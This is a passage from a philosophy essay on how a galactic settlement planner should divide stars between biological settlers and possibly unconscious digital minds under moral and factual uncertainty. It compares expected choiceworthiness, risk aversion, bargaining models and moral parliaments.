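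Lloyd gives three reasons for treating the two kinds of doubt differently. The first is that moral theories are hard to compare. The second is that factual gambles can average out. Someone who bets on a die thousands of times will almost certainly do best by maximising expected value each time, but a false moral theory is false every time. This is true, but it does not distinguish Omar's case from Ruth's, because the minds in her digital colonies could all turn out not to be conscious. Anyone who thinks Ruth should maximise expected value has to justify it without relying on repetition, and the same justification might work for Omar.

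Lloyd's third reason is that moral theories disagree about how much risk to accept. If we must handle moral doubt as we handle factual doubt, someone unsure how cautious to be about facts will also be unsure how cautious to be about moral theories, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues would accept extra caution about moral risk if and only if it is right for factual risk. Lloyd avoids the regress by letting people be certain of a separate rule for moral doubt, but it is hard to see why anyone should be certain of such a rule when they are so uncertain about everything else in ethics.

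Kaczmarek and colleagues add that a good compromise seems more appealing in ethics than a good gamble. They do not think this refutes maximising expected choiceworthiness, and their intuition is about dividing resources between moral theories. Lloyd declines to extend it to doubt about facts. He cites evidence that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered the reverse often put four-fifths into stocks. He regards this as a bias, but he thinks that someone with 60 percent credence in a theory that favours health charities, and 40 percent in one that favours future generations, may sensibly divide their donations 60 to 40.

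So even the critics of the analogy give Ruth no reason to reserve 20 percent of the stars because of her 20 percent doubt, though they might give Omar one.

### Disputes that may have no factual answer

McClelland expects we will remain unable to tell whether an AI is conscious, but that inability would not make the question a moral one. A coin that fell into the sea landed heads or tails even if nobody ever finds it. Ruth can still use a probability for a fact she will never learn.

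Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about whether a system is conscious. If Mogensen is right about vagueness, it may be indeterminate whether a system that is partly like a brain has experiences, and no further research would settle the matter. People would have to decide how much to care about borderline minds. Illusionism would force a similar choice about every mind, including our own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe one way to choose. They suggest that one purpose of the concept of welfare is to pick out beings whose interests our rules should cover so that everyone can live together. That purpose depends on what a being does rather than what it feels, so we might do best to refine the concept accordingly. Someone who accepted this would be choosing what to value, and would have no reason to prefer biological settlers to digital ones that behaved the same way.

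Suppose a planner thinks there is a 70 percent chance that uploads are definitely conscious, a 15 percent chance that they definitely are not, and a 15 percent chance that there is no fact of the matter. The planner is also torn between two forms of total utilitarianism, one that counts borderline minds fully and one that does not count them at all. Delegates for the first would give each upload an 85 percent chance of counting, and delegates for the second would give it 70 percent. If *R* is a million, neither group would ask for a hedge, and the second would do so only if the planner put the chance that uploads are definitely conscious below one in a million.

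A convinced illusionist might think it was that low. But if only the kind of consciousness that illusionists deny mattered, then on their view nobody would matter, including the biological settlers. The reason to favour the settlers would have to be something else about them, such as being alive.

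## What maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends

Maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends the same plan for Ruth and Omar if a human life counts the same on both of Omar's theories and, on the theory he favours, a digital life without feelings is as good as a biological one. Then *p* can stand for either Ruth's 80 percent confidence that digital minds are conscious or Omar's 80 percent confidence that a life can be good without feelings.

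### If every life adds the same amount

Let one unit be the value of all the biological people that the settled resources could support. A hedge share of *s* provides *s* units whatever the truth about digital minds. The other resources provide *R*(1 − *s*) units if digital lives count and nothing if they do not. The expected value of the settlement is therefore

*s* + *pR*(1 − *s*).

Turning an all-digital settlement into an all-biological one gains 1 unit and gives up *pR* units. Expected value changes at a constant rate as the biological share *s* rises, so a mixture is never better than both extremes. The best share is 0 if *p* is greater than 1/*R* and 1 if *p* is less than 1/*R*.

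With habitats all around each star, *R* is about 10⁶, so the break-even probability is about one in a million, and biological people should get nothing unless *p* is below that. With one planet per star, *R* is about 10¹⁵, and the break-even probability falls to about one in 10¹⁵. The published range for emulations, roughly 0.5 to 0.9, is far above both. Even someone who was 99.9 percent sure that Searle was right about computers, and gave the other 0.1 percent to functionalism, would send only emulations.

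Doubts about the other quantities make little difference. Omar might think that an unfelt life is worth only a thousandth of a biological one. With *R* at a million, his break-even probability would rise to one in a thousand, still far below 80 percent. Ruth might think there is a 10 percent chance that computers will never improve much and *R* will be 1, and a 90 percent chance that *R* will be a million. The average would still be about 900,000.

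Giving 0.01 percent of the resources to biological settlers would reduce the expected value by only about 0.01 percent, so someone who wanted a small hedge for other reasons could have one and keep nearly all of the expected value. A strict total utilitarian would still object. If *R* is a million, Ruth would lose 80 units, or 80 times as many lives as an entirely biological settlement could hold.

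The rule recommends against the hedge because the hedge gives up much more expected value than it adds. People buy home insurance that costs more than it pays out on average because losing a house hurts far more than a thousand times as much as losing a thousandth of its price. That reason is missing here, and Ruth could have a similar one only if the first conscious lives mattered more than later ones.

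### If each extra life adds less

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes a choice between $49 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The toss pays $50 on average, so someone who maximises expected dollars takes it. Standard expected utility theory also permits a more cautious person to take the $49, because each extra dollar can add less utility than the one before.

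The same can be true of lives. Let *W* be the number of conscious lives, and suppose that the worth of one more is proportional to 1/*W*^*g*. Economists call *g* the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When *g* is 0, every life adds the same amount. When *g* is 1, doubling the population halves the worth of an extra life, so every doubling adds the same total value. When *g* is 2, doubling the population cuts the worth of an extra life to a quarter, and total value has a ceiling. Doubling today's population would take the world halfway from its present value to that ceiling. The same formula can describe either how good the lives are or how cautious the planner is.

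The best hedge share follows in four steps, with lives again measured in units of the full biological population.

1. If digital minds are conscious, there are *s* + *R*(1 − *s*) units of conscious life. If they are not, there are only *s* units.
2. Shift a small amount of resources from digital to biological settlers. If digital minds are not conscious, which has probability 1 − *p*, each unit shifted adds one unit of life, and that unit is worth 1/*s*^*g*.
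3. If digital minds are conscious, which has probability *p*, the same shift removes *R* − 1 units, each worth 1/(*s* + *R*(1 − *s*))^*g*.
4. At the best share, the expected gain equals the expected loss. When *R* is large, *R* − 1 is almost *R*, and the conscious population in step 3 is almost *R*(1 − *s*). Rearranging then gives:

*s*/(1 − *s*) ≈ ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*g*) × *R*^((*g* − 1)/*g*)

For Ruth, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The table applies the formula to the Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars.

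| *g* | *s*/(1 − *s*) when *p* = 0.8 | Hedge if *R* = 10⁶ | Hedge if *R* = 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.0625/*R* | About 6,000 stars | Less than one star |
| **1** | 0.25 | 20 percent of the stars | 20 percent of the stars |
| **2** | 0.5 × √*R* | 99.8 percent of the stars | All but about 6,000 stars |

A higher *R* has two opposite effects. Each star given to biological people means forgoing more digital lives, which is a reason to give them fewer stars. But if digital minds are conscious, there will be so many of them that each matters less, which is a reason to give biological people more. As *R* grows, the share of stars given to biological people shrinks towards zero if *g* is below 1, because the first effect is stronger, and rises to almost all of them if *g* is above 1, because the second is stronger.

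The two effects cancel exactly when *g* is 1. Only proportions then matter, so losing a fifth of the digital population is equally bad whether that population is a billion or 10³⁶. The hedge is always 1 − *p*, so biological people would get between 10 and 50 percent of the stars under the published range of *p* for emulations. Kaczmarek and colleagues favour a similar proportional split between moral theories, but for different reasons.

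Hedges much smaller than these can achieve most of the expected improvement. Suppose that *R* is 10¹⁵, each star can hold ten billion biological people, and another ten billion stay on Earth. When *g* is 1, the ideal hedge is 20 percent, but a hedge of 0.01 percent achieves about 70 percent of the expected improvement. When *g* is 2, the formula gives biological people nearly the whole galaxy. Yet if digital minds feel nothing, the 10¹⁷ settlers in a 0.01 percent hedge would close all but a ten-millionth of the gap between the value of Earth's population alone and the ceiling. A planner who thinks value levels off quickly therefore has a strong reason to send some biological settlers, but only a very weak reason to fill more than a few million stars with them.

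Another kind of caution changes the weight given to probabilities but not the value of lives. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a gamble between two outcomes is worth the value of the worse one plus a fraction of the difference in value between them. For a cautious person, this fraction is smaller than the probability of the better outcome. If Ruth squares her probabilities, for example, she multiplies the difference by 0.64 instead of 0.8.

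When every life adds the same amount, the risk weight replaces *p* in the formula for expected value, so Ruth still sends only one kind of settler. But if diminishing value already supports a hedge, risk weighting can enlarge it. If *g* is 1, squaring the probabilities would raise Ruth's hedge from 20 to 36 percent.

### Whether value does level off

In Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss an argument that value levels off as resources grow. They compare a guaranteed utopia that never leaves the solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001 percent chance of a nearly perfect future across the universe and otherwise ends in extinction. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is vastly better, which many people find hard to accept. A theory on which total value has a ceiling can avoid that conclusion.

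A low ceiling on value, however, would not strengthen the case for sending biological settlers. If a good society in one solar system achieves more than half of all the value that anyone could achieve, the people who stay at home can achieve that much themselves, and a galaxy of unconscious digital minds beyond them is only a modest loss. The case for the hedge depends on a theory in which one inhabited system falls far short of the ceiling but ten million might come close.

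One reason for a ceiling is that near-copies of the same life may add less and less value. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, pictures all possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and those nearby. Each further similar experience adds less light than the last, and no point can exceed a certain brightness. In a simplified version with nine regions, endless copies of one excellent life produce a value of less than 6, while a varied population can approach 9.

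This would make *R* a poor measure of what biological settlers displace. A trillion copies of one efficient digital mind would count for much less than a trillion different minds, so replacing some of the copies with biological people would lose less value than it appears to. It would also limit how many biological settlers are worth sending, since the billionth city of people much like us would add little. MacAskill does not say how many similar experiences it takes before the effect becomes strong, so the view favours a modest hedge but does not determine its size. He also notes that we may like variety partly because it hedges against uncertainty about what has value, though he thinks we would still like it to some extent without that uncertainty.

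The main difficulty for any such theory is that lives elsewhere affect the worth of new ones. In a comment on MacAskill's forum post about *The Saturation View*, Tobias Häberli objected that a deep and happy life would add almost nothing if enough similar people lived far away. An extra victim of torture would also hardly matter if there was already enough similar torture. MacAskill accepts that the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept. It is alarming that a planner who relied on the view could launch settlers to the ten-millionth star while giving their misery very little weight.

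Distant lives could also remove the reason for a hedge. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) call a theory additive if the value of a world is a sum to which each being contributes independently. The total view is additive, unlike the average view. They show that many non-additive theories have nearly the same practical implications as some additive theory when there are enough people whom our choices do not affect. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why this happens to theories with a ceiling. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Our actions would then change its total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch.

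With *g* at 1, maximising expected choiceworthiness stops recommending Ruth's hedge once the number of conscious beings elsewhere exceeds a quarter of the biological population that the settled stars could hold. With *g* at 2 and *R* at a million, it stops once they number about 500 times that population. A universe with many inhabited galaxies could easily exceed both limits. But Ruth should count only beings who would be conscious even if computers cannot be. If most other civilisations have also become digital, they will have no more conscious beings than ours in the case she is insuring against, and the argument against her hedge is somewhat weaker.

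A planner could avoid the problem by caring only about the difference our own civilisation makes. But this has a serious defect as a theory of what would be best for the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such a planner might choose one option even though another gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

Suffering is another problem for theories with a low ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a theory that adds up good and bad things separately, levels each total off in the same way, and then combines them. If one good solar system gets halfway to the ceiling, one terrible solar system gets halfway to the floor. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then lose more than half of its possible value if one part in 10²² of it was bad. On this theory, settling ten million stars as a hedge would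 be worse than settling one, unless almost none of the settlers suffered.

### Putting theories on an equal scale

All these calculations assume that a human life counts the same on each of the planner's moral theories. The alternative is to give each theory the same amount at stake. In the simplest version, the gap between the best and worst options is 1 on every theory.

For Omar, the theory that only conscious minds matter then gives the settlement a value of *s*. The theory that unfelt lives matter gives it a value of 1 − *s*, whether each biological person displaces ten digital minds or 10¹⁵. The expected value is

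(1 − *p*)*s* + *p*(1 − *s*).

The recommendation no longer depends on *R*. Everything goes to digital minds if *p* is above one half and to biological people if it is below. Some philosophers prefer to equalise the variance of each theory's values instead of the range, but the result is the same here because the values in both of Omar's theories are linear in *s*.

With two theories, following one's favourite theory, which means acting on the moral theory one thinks most probable and ignoring the others, has the same result. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, object that someone with only 10 percent credence in their favourite theory might choose an option they are 90 percent sure is much worse than another.

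The rule also depends on how people count theories. Suppose a planner gives 40 percent credence to the theory that only conscious minds matter and 60 percent to the theory that unfelt lives can be good. The planner's favourite theory then supports digital settlers. If the planner notices that the 60 percent is split equally between a theory about satisfied desires and a theory about achievement, the favourite theory now supports biological settlers, though the planner's beliefs about who matters have not changed. Scaling the theories equally avoids this problem, because the two 30 percent theories still add up in support of digital settlers.

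Equal scaling also has a problem, because adding an option that nobody would choose can change its recommendation. Suppose somebody proposes filling the galaxy with digital minds that live in misery. On the theory that digital lives matter, this doubles the gap between the best and worst options, so the difference between good digital lives and biological ones now takes up only half the scale. The break-even value of *p* rises from one half to two thirds, and a planner with a *p* of 0.6 would switch from sending only digital minds to sending only biological people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the scale using only options that no other option beats on every theory, which would exclude the miserable galaxy.

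A deeper objection is that the size of the stakes ought to matter. Equal scaling would ignore it if engineers found a way to run a thousand times as many digital minds on the same power. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar problem about astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If every theory must have the same gap between extinction and the best possible future, this discovery should have made people give unlimited theories of value less than a billionth of their previous weight in ordinary choices, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd. Baker likewise argues that statistical scaling prevents improbable theories from dominating decisions only by making the rule insensitive to what is at stake.

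Moorhouse and MacAskill also show how much the choice of scale can matter to a planner who is unsure whether value levels off. They give equal credence to three forms of utilitarianism: one with no limits on value, one with a ceiling, and one with both a ceiling and a floor. They then compare a safe plan with an ambitious one.

| Outcome | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly the best possible future** | 5% | 70% |
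| **Good society in one solar system** | 90% | 0% |
| **Extinction** | 5% | 20% |
| **Terrible future** | 0% | 10% |

If the gap between extinction and the best future is the same on every theory, the safe plan is much better than the ambitious one, which is far worse than certain extinction. If the theories have equal variance, the safe plan is only slightly better. If the scale depends on which outcomes each pair of theories seems to agree about, the ambitious plan is much better. A partly biological settlement resembles the safe plan, so its appeal could depend just as much on the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the last two methods the most plausible. On both, the gap between extinction and the best future is largest for the theory without limits, which favours an all-digital galaxy if *p* is reasonably high.

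### Fanaticism

Without equal scaling, the rule can lead to fanaticism. If *R* were a million, a planner who was 99.99 percent sure that digital minds feel nothing would still send only digital minds, and would almost certainly fill the galaxy with minds that feel nothing. Ruth's plan does not depend on a tiny probability, because she acts on the hypothesis she thinks most likely. It may still be reckless, since it leaves a 20 percent chance of the same outcome.

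Greaves and Ord show that when populations are large, an improbable moral theory regularly determines what maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends. They imagine someone who divides their credence among the total view, the average view, person-affecting views, and views on which extra people add less value as the population grows. As the number of possible space settlers rises, the stakes in favour of settlement keep growing on the total view. The other views may oppose settlement, but the stakes on them stay below a fixed limit. With enough settlers, any credence in the total view, however small, is enough to make settlement the recommended option.

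Greaves and Ord test whether this could happen in practice by supposing that humans could settle 100,000 planets. Each colony would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of the Earth's population and half its quality of life. In exchange, people on Earth would accept a 10 percent lower quality of life for a century. If helping an existing person has the same value on the total view as on a person-affecting view, a hundred million times as much is at stake on the total view. A credence in the total view of slightly more than one in a hundred million would therefore be enough to favour settlement. With only ten colonies that each lasted a thousand years, the ratio would still be 50 to 1.

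The total view favours biological settlers in this example because the alternative is to send nobody. When the alternative is digital minds, it favours them, and it can outweigh theories that would support a hedge. Suppose Ruth is nearly certain that each doubling of the population adds the same value, which by itself would justify giving biological people 20 percent of the stars. She has a credence of one in a trillion in the total view, and the two theories agree on the value of one extra life today. If *R* is 10¹⁵ and each star can hold ten billion biological people, so much is at stake under the total view that she should send no biological settlers.

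The theory that dominates need not be the total view. On critical-level views, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. Someone with 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a critical-level view should act, in these large cases, as though they had 50 percent credence in a single critical-level view with a threshold one-fifth as high. If settlers' welfare were likely to fall below this combined threshold, the rule would favour sending nobody, biological or digital.

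Greaves and Ord accept that results like these can count against the rule. Someone who is more than 99.9999 percent sure that burning cats for fun is terrible should not be led to do it by a tiny credence that it is wonderful. They also discuss Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. Since you cannot be certain the stranger is lying, a large enough promise gives handing over the wallet the highest expected value. Greaves and Ord take this as a reason to change how the rule handles extremely small probabilities but keep the rest of it. It is still sensible, for example, to insure a house against a disaster that has less than a 1 percent chance of happening.

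Greaves and Ord think space settlement is more like the house than the mugging. Philosophers have found serious problems with every theory of population ethics, so an honest inquirer should probably give the total view at least 1 percent credence. Settling space also isn't repugnant in the way that burning cats is. This is a fair defence of settlement, but Greaves and Ord do not consider replacing nearly all future people with machines, which would strike many as repugnant. That choice can also involve far smaller probabilities, which brings it much closer to the mugging. If *R* is 10¹⁵, the rule recommends sending only digital minds even when the chance that they are conscious is one in a trillion. Greaves and Ord allow that it would be reasonable to reject the rule over such results, though anyone who did would need to find a better one.

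Baker says MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is equally a problem for decisions under factual uncertainty, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this. One popular solution is to limit how much anything can matter to a person. But someone who is unsure about ethics will have some credence in theories without a limit, and those theories will dominate the calculation. Such theories are hard to rule out, because helping one more orphan seems to matter just as much however many orphans there already are. Baker concludes that the rule is significantly less plausible than rivals that are not fanatical.

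Avoiding fanaticism also has a drawback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any decision theory that avoids it must be timid, meaning that in some cases it rules out accepting a slightly smaller chance of success, however much larger the reward becomes. A timid planner might refuse to lower the chance of a good future by one in a billion, even if that future would be a trillion times better.

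A simple remedy for fanaticism is to ignore any hypothesis with a probability below, say, one in a thousand. The planner who was 99.99 percent sure that digital minds feel nothing would then send only biological people. Ruth would still send no biological people if she accepted the total view, because her 80 percent confidence in digital consciousness is well above any such cutoff.

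## What bargaining models and moral parliaments recommend

When a planner maximises expected choiceworthiness, a tiny credence in the total view can control the decision, because so many lives are at stake on that view. Bargaining models prevent this by tying a theory's influence to the planner's credence in it. They matter more for Omar than for Ruth, because Ruth's doubt is factual and gives biological settlers no delegates. Omar is certain that digital minds feel nothing but unsure whether that makes their lives worthless. His digital delegate, with a weight *p* of 0.8, thinks a life without feelings can be good. His biology delegate, with a weight of 0.2, counts only lives with feelings.

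### Why the biology delegate gets a fifth

The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that party's weight. A party's gain is its improvement over a fallback, which is what it would get if the talks failed. Here the parties are moral theories, which do not actually negotiate, so somebody has to choose the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available outcome for each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals the planner's credence in it.

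Omar's hedge share takes five steps to calculate when the worst outcomes are the fallback. One unit is again the value of all the biological people the settled resources could support.

1. For the biology delegate, the worst outcome is an all-digital settlement, worth 0. A hedge share of *s* is worth *s*, so the gain is *s*.
2. For the digital delegate, the worst outcome is an all-biological settlement, worth 1. A hedge share of *s* is worth *s* + *R*(1 − *s*), so the gain is (*R* − 1)(1 − *s*).
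3. The Nash solution maximises ((*R* − 1)(1 − *s*))^*p* × *s*^(1 − *p*).
4. The factor (*R* − 1)^*p* is the same for every *s*, so it cannot affect the choice. What remains is (1 − *s*)^*p* × *s*^(1 − *p*).
5. The logarithm of that product is *p* ln(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) ln *s*. It peaks where (1 − *p*)/*s* = *p*/(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 1 − *p*.

Omar would therefore give biological people 20 percent of the stars, whether *R* is ten or 10¹⁵. This follows from a general result that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove for two theories and two options that the planner can mix in any proportion. If the fallback is the worst outcome for each theory, the Nash solution has exactly the same expected value as the lottery on each theory.

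The hedge was also 1 − *p* when each doubling of the conscious population added the same value. The two results match because maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the theories' gains, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, and a logarithm rises by the same amount with every doubling. In the bargaining model, however, each theory averages over the facts before the logarithm applies, so the logarithm leads to caution about Omar's doubt but not about Ruth's.

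Bargaining gives improbable theories little influence. A credence of one in a trillion in the total view would give its delegate a trillionth of the Milky Way, which is less than one star. Suppose another planner shares Omar's certainty that digital minds feel nothing and is 99.99 percent confident that only felt lives matter. With *R* at a million, maximising expected choiceworthiness would still mean sending only digital minds, whereas the Nash solution would give biological people all but ten million stars. The drawback, as with putting theories on an equal scale, is that the amount at stake no longer affects the result.

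The size of the hedge can depend heavily on the fallback, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If the galaxy would be left empty, the hedge is still almost exactly 20 percent. But if digital minds would spread everywhere unless somebody stopped them, the natural fallback is an all-digital galaxy. The digital delegate then loses from any agreement that includes a hedge, so there is no hedge. If failure would instead fill the galaxy with digital minds whose lives were as bad as good digital lives are good, the hedge would rise to 40 percent, because the digital delegate would have much more to lose from failure than the biology delegate, who would think that galaxy merely worthless. The remedy that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest for equal scaling, which is to ignore any option that another beats on every theory, also works here and brings the hedge back to 20 percent.

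### Tossing a coin for the galaxy

When values are linear in resources, the Nash solution rates a lottery for the entire galaxy as highly as dividing it. The biology delegate values a certain 20 billion stars exactly as much as a 20 percent chance of all 100 billion, and the digital delegate is likewise indifferent between a certain 80 billion and an 80 percent chance of them all. Yet the lottery has an 80 percent chance of producing an all-digital galaxy, which is the outcome a hedge is supposed to prevent.

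Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise this objection with the example of James, a donor torn between charities for poor people and charities for animals. Many people in his position want to split the money, but few would be just as happy to toss a coin and give it all to one side. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that either the value of donations is not really linear, or splitting is no better than choosing one charity. One could reply that if many donors tossed coins, the total would end up divided anyway. A civilisation could similarly toss a separate coin for each star. But this would also divide the galaxy, and it gives no reason to prefer dividing it to a single toss.

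Their other main objection is that the answer depends on how many choices the delegates bargain over at once. They imagine Jenny, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Total utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours the work on extinction. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to homeless people. If the delegates bargain over each decision separately, Jenny should toss a fair coin for each, including the killing. If they bargain over both together, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, so each delegate gets their way on the decision they care about more.

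The same thing could happen with stars. Suppose that nearby and distant stars are equally numerous, and that a distant star is worth only a quarter as much to the biology delegate because three out of four seed ships sent there would fail. If Omar's delegates bargain over each group separately, biological people get a fifth of each. If they bargain over both groups together, biological people get two-fifths of the nearby stars and none of the distant ones. The digital delegate gets as many stars as before, and the biology delegate's gain is 60 percent greater. The joint bargain is clearly better, and a bargain that also covered every other choice the civilisation will ever face would be better still, but nobody could work out its terms.

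In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the pair softened this judgment in the version published in 2024, where they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Theories that own stars

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, proposed giving each moral theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to that person's credence in it, then letting the theories bargain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant later developed this idea into moral marketplace theory. Each theory has a delegate who may spend its share however they like, and two delegates make a deal only if both gain. If they make no deal, each spends their own theory's share. This fallback follows from each theory owning its share, so nobody has to choose a fallback based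 on whether it gives convenient answers.

In Omar's case, the biology delegate owns a fifth of the stars from the start and sends biological people to them, while the digital delegate sends digital minds to the rest. The hedge is again 20 percent, but the biology delegate does not have to negotiate for it. A coin toss for the whole galaxy would benefit neither delegate, so they have no reason to agree to one.

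Bargaining can lead delegates to fund something that neither would have chosen alone. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. One delegate would spend its half of the money on fertility treatment and the other on contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both delegates think that bed nets against malaria do some good, though less than their favourite projects, so both gain by agreeing to spend everything on bed nets. Delegates who want as many good lives as possible might make a similar deal with delegates who want as little suffering as possible, since both could support safeguards that stop digital minds from suffering.

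Some choices cannot be divided. Suppose you could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and you have 10 percent credence in a theory that favours pushing him. In one version of the marketplace, a lottery gives that theory a 10 percent chance of determining what you do. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant disagree about whether to randomise in such cases. One finds it plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". In their alternative version, the delegates negotiate as though there will be a lottery, but the planner then does whatever would have been most likely to win, so you would not push the man. By the same reasoning, if Omar's civilisation could afford only one ship, it would send digital minds.

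Expecting a lottery still affects what the delegates agree to. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it but drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. On one theory, every animal counts equally. On another, a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Measured in giraffes, an even lottery between the delegates' favourite plans is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both delegates agree to it.

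Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant also address the problem of how many choices to include. They would include every plan that the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider all four combinations of her two choices, so her delegates should bargain over both. A civilisation could likewise make one plan for both nearby and distant stars. This principle is sensible, but it gives less guidance to an institution that could always hire more planners to consider a longer list of choices.

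Lloyd's property rights theory uses contracts to handle later choices. In one of his examples, the delegates of two equally credible theories each own 50 units of a resource now and will get another 50 later. Using the resource matters more now under one theory and more later under the other. If the delegates spend their units independently, both theories score 750. If each delegate gives the other its units in the period that matters less to its own theory, both score 1,100. Omar's biology delegate could use such a contract to give up distant stars in return for nearby ones, even if the civilisation would not reach the distant stars for millions of years.

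### A delegate who is nearly satisfied by a little

All of this assumes that the biology delegate values the ten-billionth star as much as the first. But many people who care about biological settlers mainly want humanity to survive and flourish somewhere. Their delegate might get most of what it wants from a tiny fraction of the galaxy.

Let the biology delegate's value be *s*/(*s* + *k*), where *k* is the share that would half satisfy it. If *k* is one millionth, 100,000 stars of the Milky Way's 10¹¹ are enough for that. With the worst outcomes as the fallback, the Nash solution now maximises

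(1 − *s*)^*p* × (*s*/(*s* + *k*))^(1 − *p*).

When *k* is very small, the best share is approximately

*s* ≈ √(*k*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

With *p* at 0.8, this is the square root of a quarter of a millionth, or 0.0005. The hedge falls from 20 percent to about 0.05 percent, or 50 million stars. The biology delegate is still about 99.8 percent satisfied. Credence also matters much less than before. If Omar's credence in the biology delegate's theory rose from 20 to 80 percent, the hedge would rise only from 0.05 to 0.2 percent.

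The hedge shrinks because the delegate has a lot to lose if the talks fail and very little to gain from holding out for more. Lloyd objects to this feature of the Nash solution, seeing no reason why a theory's share should depend on its attitude to risk. In Lloyd's example, a theory with 60 percent credence gets only about half of a charitable budget because it is risk-averse and the fallback is a lottery. The objection is stronger when the delegate merely dislikes the lottery's risk than when extra resources would do little good by the delegate's own standards.

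In the marketplace, the biology delegate owns a fifth of the stars. Because it is easily satisfied, it would lose only a little value by giving nearly all of them away. Even that small loss is reason enough to keep them unless it gets something in return, so being easily satisfied does not by itself leave the delegate worse off.

The digital delegate might offer to protect the biological settlers. Suppose that the settlers have a 90 percent chance of surviving alone, and that help from digital neighbours would raise this to 99 percent while using negligible resources. The biology delegate would then accept any deal that included this help and left it more than about 0.001 percent of the stars. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant would use the Nash solution to choose among the acceptable deals. They would give both delegates equal weight, because the shares the delegates own already reflect Omar's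 credences. The biology delegate would keep about 0.15 percent of the stars.

Lloyd's own theory uses a different rule, which depends only on how each delegate ranks the acceptable deals. It compares deals by the lowest rank any delegate gives them and picks the deal for which that rank is highest. The acceptable deals here run from 0.001 to 20 percent, so the rule picks the middle of that range, and the biology delegate keeps about 10 percent. Lloyd prefers his rule because it also works for theories that handle risk in ways the Nash solution cannot represent. But it doesn't account for how little the biology delegate would lose by accepting 1 percent instead of 10.

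### Parliaments that vote

Bostrom's original proposal for a moral parliament was less precise than these models. In his 2009 summary, reprinted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, the delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote.

If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, any theory with more than half of the seats could ignore all the others. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, avoid this by having the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates never do.

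Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Her credences give 40 delegates to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30 to one that also counts other vertebrates, 10 to one that counts all animals, and 20 to a rule against eating pork. The first group wants the pie, which Kira would enjoy most, but every other group strongly objects to it. Only the delegates for all animals strongly object to the clams, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, even though most delegates have a different first choice.

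The method can leave Omar with no hedge. If both groups of delegates have linear values, no division of the stars is better for both than the lottery they expect. The 80 digital delegates vote for an all-digital galaxy, the 20 biology delegates vote against it, and the majority wins. If the biology delegates are easily satisfied, a deal is possible, because they would prefer a guaranteed 25,000 stars to a 20 percent chance of the whole galaxy, and the digital delegates would give up anything less than a fifth of the stars to avoid the lottery. Newberry and Ord do not specify a formula for choosing among such deals.

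The table compares the hedges that these rules give Omar. The rows with protection use the same survival chances as before.

| Rule | Every star matters equally to the biology delegate | A millionth of the stars half satisfies the biology delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash solution, with the worst outcomes as the fallback** | 20% | 0.05% |
| **Marketplace, with nothing to trade** | 20% | 20% |
| **Marketplace, with an offer of protection** | 19% | 0.15% |
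| **Lloyd's rule, with an offer of protection** | 19% | 10% |
| **Newberry and Ord's vote** | None | Between 25,000 stars and 20% |

### A parliament with four parties

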